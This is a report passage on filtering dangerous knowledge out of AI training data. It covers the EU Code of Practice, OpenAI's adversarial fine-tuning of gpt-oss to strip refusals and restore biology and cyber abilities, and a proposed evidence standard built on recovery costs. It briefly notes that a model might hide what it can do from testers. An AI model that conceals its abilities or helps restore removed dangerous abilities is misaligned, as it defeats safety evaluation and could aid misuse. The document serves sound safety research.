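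Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

The Code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists filtering training data as an example safeguard, along with refusal training, output filters and limits on who may use the model. It does not rank them. Its example of data to filter is text that might give a model bad tendencies, such as reasoning that misrepresents how the model reached an answer. It does not mention removing knowledge about weapons, but its wording does not exclude this.

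Whichever safeguards a company picks must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. A filter that someone could undo for $50 might therefore be adequate for a model that stays on the company's servers but not for one that anyone can download. The more a company relies on a safeguard to justify a release, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard. It must also consider how likely the safeguard is to weaken later.

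A company that signs the Code sorts its models into risk tiers, which it defines mainly by what the models can do, and states which safeguards each tier needs. If filtering kept a model in a lower tier, the company would need fewer safeguards. This is probably the most direct way a designed inability could reduce a company's obligations under the Code, but the same reduction would apply to a model that happened to lack the ability.

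The Code gives more explicit relief to a "similarly safe or safer" model. The company chooses a reference model that it knows well and that either was on the market before the chapter came out or has passed a full risk assessment. The new model qualifies, for a particular risk, if it meets three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from trivial differences, on quick tests of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. And the company must not know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk.

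| Normal duty | When the company is excused |
|---|---|
| Have independent experts evaluate the model | The model is similarly safe or safer for the risk in question |
| Give independent experts free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | The same |
| Update the report on its most capable models every six months | The model is similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified |

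The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that such a model may also be exempt from publishing summaries of safety reports.

A company's new flagship model would normally fail the test of general ability, no matter how little it knew about viruses. A weaker model could often qualify without filtering. Filtering would mainly matter for models in between, such as one that matched the reference model in general ability but had learned more biology.

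Because the Code compares single versions of models, a company may also be able to put an unrestricted version through the full assessment and use it as the reference for a version without virology. The restricted version should score about the same on general tests and lower on virology. GRAM, with its removable modules, would produce such a pair. However, if the company kept the unrestricted version on its servers and published the restricted version's parameters, people could misuse the restricted version in new ways, so it would probably no longer qualify.

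The Code also comes close to requiring an operating envelope. A company must state the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing a model would no longer hold, and update its report if one of them occurs. Further training and new tools are among the changes that can require an update. For a model that lacks dangerous knowledge, access to web search would be an obvious condition to list.

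### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

For its gpt-oss release, OpenAI filtered training data and ran an unusually demanding test of what abilities an attacker could restore or add. The company published the parameters of two models and tested the larger one, gpt-oss-120b. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI reused a filter for weapons-related material from an earlier model, GPT-4o, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half.

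OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance what openly available models could do in biology. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

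Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who could spend over a million dollars on computation but could not train such a model from scratch. That is at least 20,000 times the estimated cost of the longest fine-tuning attacks in *Deep Ignorance*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm rewards a model for the answers the trainer wants:

1. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none of them.
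2. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to answer questions from public and internal collections. In early experiments the model had been furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had another model, o3, plant errors in real protocols for it to find.
3. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competitions, and kept the professional-level challenges back for the final test.

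The main comparison was with o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The table shows how the model did on four biology tests after this training.

| Test | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Planning biological attacks | Above the expert baseline, below o3, and level with other open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that people seldom write down | One point above o3, and similar to Kimi K2, an open model |
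| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in protocols | Below experts and o3, and slightly above DeepSeek R1, another open model |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments | Below o3, but clearly above the other open models |

On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It did worse than o3 in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that it had not reached the High level in either field. OpenAI also found that, on most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

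The comparison with other open models was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues did not give those models the same dangerous training and so underestimated their abilities. But a rule that allows any release slightly above the existing best could permit many small steps. If each new model scored 3 points higher than the last, ten releases would add 30 points, though no single release would look like a significant advance.

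### What the filter contributed

The gpt-oss tests provide little evidence about whether filtering worked. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini, another OpenAI model with similar general scores, to stop refusing, then compared them. Although gpt-oss had learned from about half as much biology data, it did about as well on biology tests, so they concluded that halving the data had no substantial effect.

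Halving the data on a subject is very different from removing it. Suppose a model gains 3 points on a biology test each time its biology data double. Halving the data would lower its score by 3 points, a change that other differences between two models could easily hide. Cutting the data to 1 percent would lower its score by about 20 points. The comparison also concerned the halved datasets, not the weapons filter, and o4-mini was not a matched control. To measure the filter's effect, OpenAI would have had to train a second gpt-oss without it and put both models through the same attack.

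Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker might likewise gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. That may be true of ordinary biology, but it doesn't follow for the text that the weapons filter removed.

The case for releasing gpt-oss therefore rested on an inability found in testing, though OpenAI had tried much harder than usual to overcome it. OpenAI ran all of these tests even though it had filtered the training data. Its threshold depends on what a model can help people do, so a filter helps mainly if it lowers the model's test results. OpenAI also considers "available safeguards" in its overall judgement and may have given the filter some weight there, but it has not said how much.

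### An outside review with a narrow brief

OpenAI asked METR and other outside reviewers to comment on its method before it ran the final experiments. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR counts eight as implemented and one as partly addressed.

Some of METR's advice concerned ProtocolQA, the only one of four biology tests on which OpenAI's o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. The test therefore looked especially important in rating a model below High. METR asked for further checks, and an earlier version of the test turned out to have overstated performance. OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. The training on planted errors also followed from METR's advice.

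OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High. It told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not disclose them or explain how it chose them. This is a serious gap, because nobody outside OpenAI can check gpt-oss's results against the thresholds the way anyone reviewing the BWRX-300 reactor's simulations can check the hottest cladding temperature against its limit.

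METR also worked within tight limits. Reviewers could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI had it remove a reference to an earlier draft. METR says this did not change its conclusions.

OpenAI's tests also did not cover a malicious user who picks up a version of the model that someone else has already retrained. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result.

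### An earlier meaning of "inherently safe"

The phrase "inherently safe design" entered machine learning well before anyone filtered weapons data out of a language model. Varshney (2016), in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, borrowed it from safety engineering and gave the example of an airship filled with a gas other than hydrogen. He was addressing the hazard of a model that learns an accidental pattern in its training data and then fails when conditions change.

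If a hospital sends its sickest patients to one particular X-ray machine, a model that predicts pneumonia may learn to recognise the machine, and will then make mistakes at a hospital with different equipment. Varshney proposed that developers use models simple enough for people to understand, so that somebody would notice the pattern and remove it. Developers could also leave out information that does not help cause the outcome, such as which machine took the picture. He accepted that either remedy might make the model less accurate on data like its training data.

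Leaving out the machine's identity comes close to what safety engineers call removing a hazard. Using an understandable model is less close, since a person still has to spot the problem. Neither remedy does much to prevent deliberate misuse. A simple, accurate model of which molecules are toxic would meet both of Varshney's requirements, and a poisoner could use it as easily as a drug company. A developer who calls a model "inherently safe" should therefore say whether the hazard is error or misuse, just as the IAEA wants reactor designers to name the hazard they have eliminated.

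### Should limits on ability be a separate goal?

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that developers should stop treating limits on what a model can do as part of alignment, the effort to make models follow human intentions and values. Whether a request is acceptable often depends on who is asking and why, so attackers present dangerous requests as lessons or research. Siddiqui and colleagues want some limits to apply whatever the context, such as a limit on giving detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal.

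They call this goal capability control, which is broader than designed inability because it also includes refusal training and filters on a finished system. They recommend defence in depth, with measures at every stage, because each measure can fail in its own way.

One reply is that a developer still has to decide where to set a fixed limit. Few people would object to a ban on instructions for a deadlier virus, but much of the knowledge behind those instructions is ordinary virology. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and that today's methods enforce such limits imperfectly. Even where it is impractical to set a fixed limit on a model's knowledge, it may be practical to set one on its outputs.

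One argument is that removing dangerous text from training data can make a model harder to control, because the model never learns to represent the subject well. Rathi and Radford's refusal tests suggest that this depends on how precise the filter is.

### Is safety a property of a model at all?

A more basic objection is that changing the model alone cannot make it safe. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) point out that a phishing email can look exactly like an ordinary one. The harm comes from the link or attachment, which the model may never see. A model that could not write phishing emails would therefore be unable to write ordinary emails either.

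They make a similar argument about biological weapons. They say the relevant information is already easy to find, and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Someone making such a weapon would mostly ask general questions about biology, so a model that could never help would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They conclude that the main defences should be outside the model, such as email scanners, and that companies should watch for misuse of the models they host.

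Much of this argument is about refusal, where the model has to accept or decline a request without information about the user's intent. Designed inability avoids this problem because a model that lacks an ability can't use it to help anyone, but that excludes legitimate users such as vaccine researchers as well as attackers.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to accept that this is sometimes worthwhile. They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. In a correction, they also call it a reasonable tradeoff for image models to refuse all nudity, because a model cannot tell whether the person in the picture consented. So the disagreement is partly about how much useful ability a developer has to give up along with the dangerous part. Giving up the ability to write email would be far too much, but giving up a narrow set of methods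 for enhancing viruses might not be, if a developer could isolate it.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it makes sense to intervene in the model for some risks and in the wider system for others, and that blanket statements either way don't help. This seems right, and experience in other industries supports it. ONR's narrow vessel for plutonium solution, for example, is worth having even though it rules out only one kind of accident.

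The claim that information is not the hard part also needs checking against newer models. The tests of gpt-oss covered practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, which are closer to the steps that Narayanan and Kapoor considered difficult. By August 2025 OpenAI was also treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. Good scores on written tests don't prove that a novice could do the laboratory work with a model's help, but they weaken the assumption that a model offers no more than a search engine.

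Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that developers would want to build the strongest possible attack on their own models, since they might not like the results. OpenAI built roughly that kind of attack the following year. But it also set the threshold for passing, kept it private and decided that its own model had passed, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument for having outsiders do this testing still applies.

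### The cost to legitimate research

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model can damage useful science. One recital of the EU Code therefore encourages methods that reduce biological risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precise methods take more effort than blunt ones. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that limits on ability, not alignment itself, cause most of the performance loss that people blame on safety training. This conjecture would be difficult to test because developers usually train for both at once.

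If a laboratory can easily restore a published model's knowledge of virology, it loses very little from the filter, but an attacker with the same data can restore that knowledge too. Making the knowledge harder to restore would hinder both.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can separate the two groups by offering the full version only to users it has vetted. Part of the protection then depends on the vetting, an administrative control, instead of on the model. Vetting may also exclude researchers without a well-known institution behind them, and the full version remains dangerous if someone steals it. Under the EU Code, a company normally has to include the versions with the fewest safeguards when it assesses a model's risks, so a company that filtered the public version would still have to assess the one it kept for hospitals.

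## What would have to be shown before a designed AI inability earned credit?

Current policies can relieve AI developers of some duties when a model tests as weak, but they don't specify what evidence would earn credit for how the developer built the model. This report proposes the standard below. It starts from the three US requirements for passive reactors: the designer must demonstrate each safety feature, show that the features work acceptably together, and have enough data to check its predictions.

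### What published templates ask for

The closest existing guide is a template for arguing that an AI system lacks the ability to help with serious cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, break that claim into smaller ones until a test result can support each of them:

1. The developer lists ways the system could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. For example, someone with technical training but no security expertise might use the system to find weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer must test at least the easiest attacks, since a system that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones.
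2. It chooses safe proxy tasks, such as finding a piece of text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable computer system. Ideally, people with only an internet search try the same tasks, so that the developer knows what score would represent real help.
3. It tests the system and argues that the testers drew out its full ability. Against sophisticated attackers, this means improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until more effort brings little gain.

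Goemans and colleagues also list "defeaters", or reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, a developer may choose tasks its system happens to do badly, or a hostile state may have private data that would make its fine-tuning more effective than the testers'.

This works well for a found inability, but the template doesn't require an explanation of why the system lacks the ability. A filtered model and an unfiltered one that failed the same tests would have the same safety case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes the same template and applies Assurance 2.0, a method for building a safety case and judging how much confidence it deserves. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* leaves more room to credit design, because it accepts inspection of a system's mechanism as evidence alongside tests.

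### The proposed standard

The table lists eight requirements. The third, fourth and fifth adapt the three US demands, and the others come from nuclear regulators' practice and the weaknesses of AI filtering.

| Requirement | What the developer provides | What would defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Precise claim | The missing ability, and the operating envelope within which the model lacks it | The model shows the ability inside the envelope, or people routinely use it outside |
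| Records | What the filter removed and kept, and how often it made mistakes | Auditors find enough dangerous text in the training data to teach the ability |
| Performance | A comparison with a matched control model, and the recovery cost | The model does about as well as the control, or testers restore the ability for less than the claimed cost |
| Interactions | Tests with documents, tools, fine-tuning and other models, alone and together | A combination that the envelope allows brings the ability back |
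| Validated prediction | A forecast from smaller models, checked at full size | The full-size result falls outside the margin stated in advance |
| Independent tests | Access for outsiders who choose their own tasks and attacks | Outsiders restore the ability much more cheaply |
| Retained safeguards | Other protections, and evidence that they fail independently | One attack defeats both the inability and the other protections |
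| Re-examination | New tests after any relevant change, and at fixed intervals | A change brings the ability back, or the developer doesn't retest |

### Stating the claim and keeping records

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model with 64 billion parameters and filters laboratory methods for making viruses more dangerous out of the training data. It runs the model on its own servers and lets business customers fine-tune it on their own data. It currently screens that customer data for virology and would like to stop.

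A safety case is for a stated use, so the company might claim that its model completes no more than 1 percent of a defined set of virus-enhancement tasks without documents or search tools, even after fine-tuning with up to $20,000 of computation. It chose that limit because the screening is meant to stop customers with up to $20,000 to spend. A claim such as "the model is safe for biology" would be useless because no test could show that it was false.

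The company then has to enforce the envelope. ONR expects a nuclear safety case to identify the limits and conditions that keep a plant safe, and the procedures staff must follow. If the company's claim excludes web search, somebody must make sure the product team doesn't add it later. The company should also state whether the claim still holds if somebody steals the model's parameters.

Records of the filtering should include the data sources, the filter's settings, samples of what it removed and kept, and its error rate. Few companies publish anything like this. *Deep Ignorance* lists several developers that mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, and reports that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result.

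Error rates matter because a few mistakes can do a lot of damage. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier still disagreed with their reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. When they added random errors, even a small increase made filtering noticeably less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but the model then lost more useful knowledge.

### Measuring performance by recovery cost

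The matched unfiltered model must have the ability, or the comparison cannot show that filtering removed it. *Deep Ignorance* trained its models long enough that the unfiltered one reached 50 percent on a public test of biological knowledge. Rathi and Radford could not use multiple-choice tests on their smaller models, because even the unfiltered ones were too weak for the scores to mean anything.

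The developer then measures how much further training the filtered model needs to reach the control's level. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this at four model sizes, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text. For some models they also used what they call suppression, in which every 50 ordinary training steps were followed by one that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical text each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

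| Parameters | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Documents filtered, then unlearning with RMU | Documents filtered, with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

With suppression, recovery at the largest size took about 20 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. But that was still only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 percent of the text the model had trained on, and every method in the table failed against at least one of the attacks that Glarou and Jaggi tried.

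*Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, reports substantial resistance to fine-tuning on as many as 305 million tokens, about 3,000 times as much text as undid filtering in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different models, subjects and measures. *Deep Ignorance* scored answers to questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted text. The choice of measure also mattered within Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, where the suppressed model's advantage over the token-filtered one on medical questions had disappeared by the end of a longer attack. A developer should therefore define recovery by the tasks named in its claim and publish the whole recovery curve, not just the point where it crosses a threshold.

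The measured difficulty of recovering a removed ability also depends on the unit. As the models trained on filtered documents got larger, the text needed for recovery fell from 0.13 to 0.10 million tokens, but the computation needed rose about sevenfold because larger models use more computation per token. A developer could therefore truthfully report that its safeguard got weaker with size, measured in text, or stronger, measured in computation. It should give both figures, along with the skill an attacker would need and whether the missing text is easy to obtain.

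A measured recovery cost is also only an upper bound on what an attacker would have to spend. If testers restore an ability for $400, the cheapest possible attack costs $400 or less, but the developer needs to show that no attack would cost less than some minimum. The best available evidence for a minimum is that many different attacks have failed at a much higher budget, though somebody may still invent a better one.

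### Testing combinations

Developers would have to test attacks in combination as well as separately, because the *Deep Ignorance* models that used both filtering and circuit breaking failed only when an attacker both fine-tuned them and supplied a document.

Documents, tools, fine-tuning and a second model can each be present or absent, which makes 16 combinations. Testers can save time by starting with all four. If the model still fails, the weaker combinations need only spot checks, which are necessary because a model can do worse with more help, for example if a long document distracts it. If the model succeeds, the testers remove the additions one at a time to find out which ones mattered, and the developer has to exclude those from the envelope or withdraw the claim.

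The tests with documents also need a second comparison, with a person who has the same documents but no model, to show how much danger the model adds.

AI safeguards, like a reactor's safety features, also affect one another. Rathi and Radford found that their filtered models had trouble distinguishing text about neurology from text about infectious disease, two subjects they had tried to remove. It may therefore be hard to train such a model to refuse questions about one removed subject while answering questions about another. But they expect a capable model without built-in knowledge to reason at length before it can do a dangerous task, which would give monitoring software more to examine.

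### Forecasting the full-size result

Training a full-size unfiltered model as a control would roughly double the cost of training, so the standard calls for pairs of smaller models, one filtered and one unfiltered. The developer uses them to forecast how the full-size filtered model will perform and what it will take to restore the ability. It records the forecast before training the full-size model and checks it afterward.

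The suppression results show why the check is necessary. Suppose somebody had used the two smallest models to forecast the third, assuming that the number of tokens needed for recovery rises by the same proportion each time model size doubles. The forecast would have been about 0.59 million tokens, but the measured figure was 1.58 million. A line fitted to the three smallest models does better, predicting about 2.6 million for the largest, compared with a measured 2.09 million. But this test is imperfect because Glarou and Jaggi used weaker suppression at the largest size. A developer that wants credit for a forecast should use the same method for every model in the series.

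The first forecast erred on the safe side, but a developer can't count on that. ONR wants safety cases to offset uncertainty with cautious assumptions, so the developer could base its claim on the low end of the forecast range.

### The example with numbers

The company in the example tests its full-size model on 300 tasks, drawn independently and at random from a large collection of realistic requests, without any fine-tuning. It fails them all. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 300 times. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

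(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 percent

A shortcut called the rule of three is to divide 3 by the number of trials. Here that gives 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent.

This is decent evidence about customers whose requests resemble the collection. It doesn't limit what a determined attacker could do, for three reasons:

- An attacker can keep trying. If the true rate were 1 percent and attempts were independent, 300 attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success.
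- An attacker doesn't choose requests at random. If one request in 10,000 exposed the ability, the testers would have had a 97 percent chance of missing it. Someone who had learned of that request could use it every time.
- Fine-tuning changes the model. The 300 trials were on a model that an attacker with a training budget wouldn't be using.

The same arithmetic applies to an audit of the training data. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen documents that the filter kept and find nothing dangerous, up to 0.1 percent of all the documents it kept could still be dangerous, which is 500,000 in a collection of 500 million. Auditors would learn more by searching for the kinds of text a filter is likely to miss, such as translations, or by planting dangerous documents to see whether the filter catches them.

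Recovery cost fills part of the gap by putting a price on the fine-tuning route. Suppose that the company's smaller models gave these results:

| Parameters | Computation needed to restore the ability |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | $20 |
| 4 billion | $60 |
| 16 billion | $180 |
| 64 billion (forecast) | $540 |

The cost of restoring the ability triples each time the model quadruples in size. The company states in advance that it will accept a result within a factor of two of its $540 forecast, or $270 to $1,080. Its testers then restore the full-size model's ability for $400.

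The forecast passes, but the claim fails because the company said the inability would survive $20,000 of fine-tuning, and $400 was enough to restore the ability. The company must therefore keep screening its customers' data. It could make a narrower claim about the model without fine-tuning, which the 300 trials support. If it had looked only at those trials, it might have dropped the screening, which was the only safeguard against a customer restoring the ability.

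### Outside checks, other safeguards and later changes

Outsiders should repeat the most important tests with their own tasks and attacks, much as the NRC ran its own experiments on passive cooling. They would need the model's parameters, the smaller control models and a sample of the removed text. If they restored the example model's ability for $40, the company's estimate would be ten times too high, and an assessor should doubt the rest of its attack testing.

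The developer should also keep its other safeguards and show that they don't all fail together. Someone who fine-tunes a published model on the virology papers removed from its training data can train it to stop refusing requests in the same run. The data filter and the refusal training might each look strong in separate tests, but this attacker could defeat both at once. Monitoring on a company's own servers is more independent, because fine-tuning the model doesn't switch off the monitoring.

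ONR expects operators to update a safety case after changes to the plant, its surroundings or the research behind the case, and to review the whole case periodically. For an AI model, further training and new tools would count as changes to the plant. A newly published dataset that contains the missing text, or a drop in the price of computation, could count as a change in its surroundings. If the price of computation halves, the dollar cost of recovering the ability also halves, even if the model hasn't changed.

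### Levels of credit

A developer should be able to get some benefit from a filter without meeting the full standard. Under the proposed levels of credit, a developer would have to provide more evidence to get more relief.

| Level | What the developer gets | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Supporting evidence | The filter counts in the safety argument, with no relief | A precise claim, records, and a comparison with a matched control at a smaller size |
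| 2. Fewer repeated tests | Minor updates need a short check instead of the full set of dangerous-ability tests | Level 1, plus a measured recovery cost, a forecast that held at full size, and a list of changes that trigger full tests |
| 3. A lighter safeguard | For example, reviewing a sample of virology conversations instead of all of them | Level 2, plus tests of combinations and independent confirmation |
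| 4. Relief from a safeguard | The developer may drop one named protection against one named hazard | Level 3, plus failure of every permitted attack at ten times the budget of the attackers the safeguard is meant to stop |

The factor of ten in Level 4 is a judgement. Some margin is needed because testers may not have found the cheapest attack, and an assessor could reasonably ask for a larger one. In the example, attacks costing $200,000 would have to fail before the company could stop screening.

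Level 3 resembles the NRC's treatment of the AP1000's backup diesel generators, which have lighter duties but are still required. At Level 4, the evidence must also address the purpose of the safeguard the developer wants to remove. For example, a test of what a model can recall would not justify removing a filter that stops users from supplying dangerous documents.

Open models need stronger evidence than hosted ones at every level. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer cannot effectively take an open model offline, so its safety case needs more foresight. If a hosted model loses its credit, an assessor can still tell the developer to restore a safeguard.

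### Objections

The standard would make filtering more expensive, and small developers might give up on it. The extra training would be limited because small models take much less computation to train. If training data grow in proportion to a model's size, computation grows with the square of the size. In the example, pairs of models at 1, 4 and 16 billion parameters would together add about 13 percent to the computation for the full-size model, while a full-size control would add 100 percent. Omitting the 16-billion pair would cut the addition to under 1 percent but make the forecast much less certain.

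The larger expense may come if the filter fails, since Siddiqui and colleagues note that a developer would then have to retrain the model on different data. The developer could use the smaller models to catch a bad filter before paying for the full run. Attack testing and outside review also cost money, and nobody has published a good estimate for a whole programme. Level 1 is meant to be cheap enough for developers that could not afford the rest.

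There is no agreed scaling law for removing abilities. Rathi and Radford's largest models had 1.8 billion parameters and Glarou and Jaggi's had just over 1 billion, which is far too small to show how removal works in the largest commercial models. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could become less effective beyond some size, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples the filter misses.

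The standard requires a forecast for one method and one family of models, followed by a measurement at full size, so it doesn't need a law that holds for all methods and models. But a gradual trend in small models can't rule out a sudden change between the largest of them and the full-size model. Credit should therefore stop at the largest size the developer has tested.

The tests themselves can be dangerous, because an unfiltered control model may have the ability that the developer is trying to keep out of the world, and a successful recovery test recreates it. Prototype reactors pose a similar problem, so the NRC may require extra protection during testing. AI testers could likewise keep the control models small, run them on isolated computers and delete the restored models afterwards.

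Testers could more safely do most of the work on a harmless subject such as medicine. But a filter that works for medicine may not work as well for virology, so the final tests would still have to use the real subject. OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss shows that a large company can run such tests internally. Giving outsiders the same access would create another place where someone could steal a dangerous model, and the standard doesn't fully solve that problem.

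**Hidden abilities.** As with unlearning, a method might make a model fail tests without making the ability much harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi found an example when they compared two ways of handling the running record of recent adjustments that a training algorithm keeps. In some models, ordinary training and suppression shared one record, and in others each had its own. At the smallest model size, sharing raised error on medical text by 11 points, compared with half a point for separate records, which made sharing seem far more effective. Yet the two models took almost the same amount of medical text to restore, because nearly all of the extra error disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

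Recovery tests are a good defence against this kind of mistake, so the standard requires them even when a model's test scores are close to zero. They are less reliable if a model hides what it can do. Goemans and colleagues consider fine-tuning good evidence against that too, but accept that it could fail if the examples are poor. A filtered model might also fail a test only because it has never seen the technical terms in the questions. Testers should therefore include plain-language versions that define each term, since an attacker could easily do the same.
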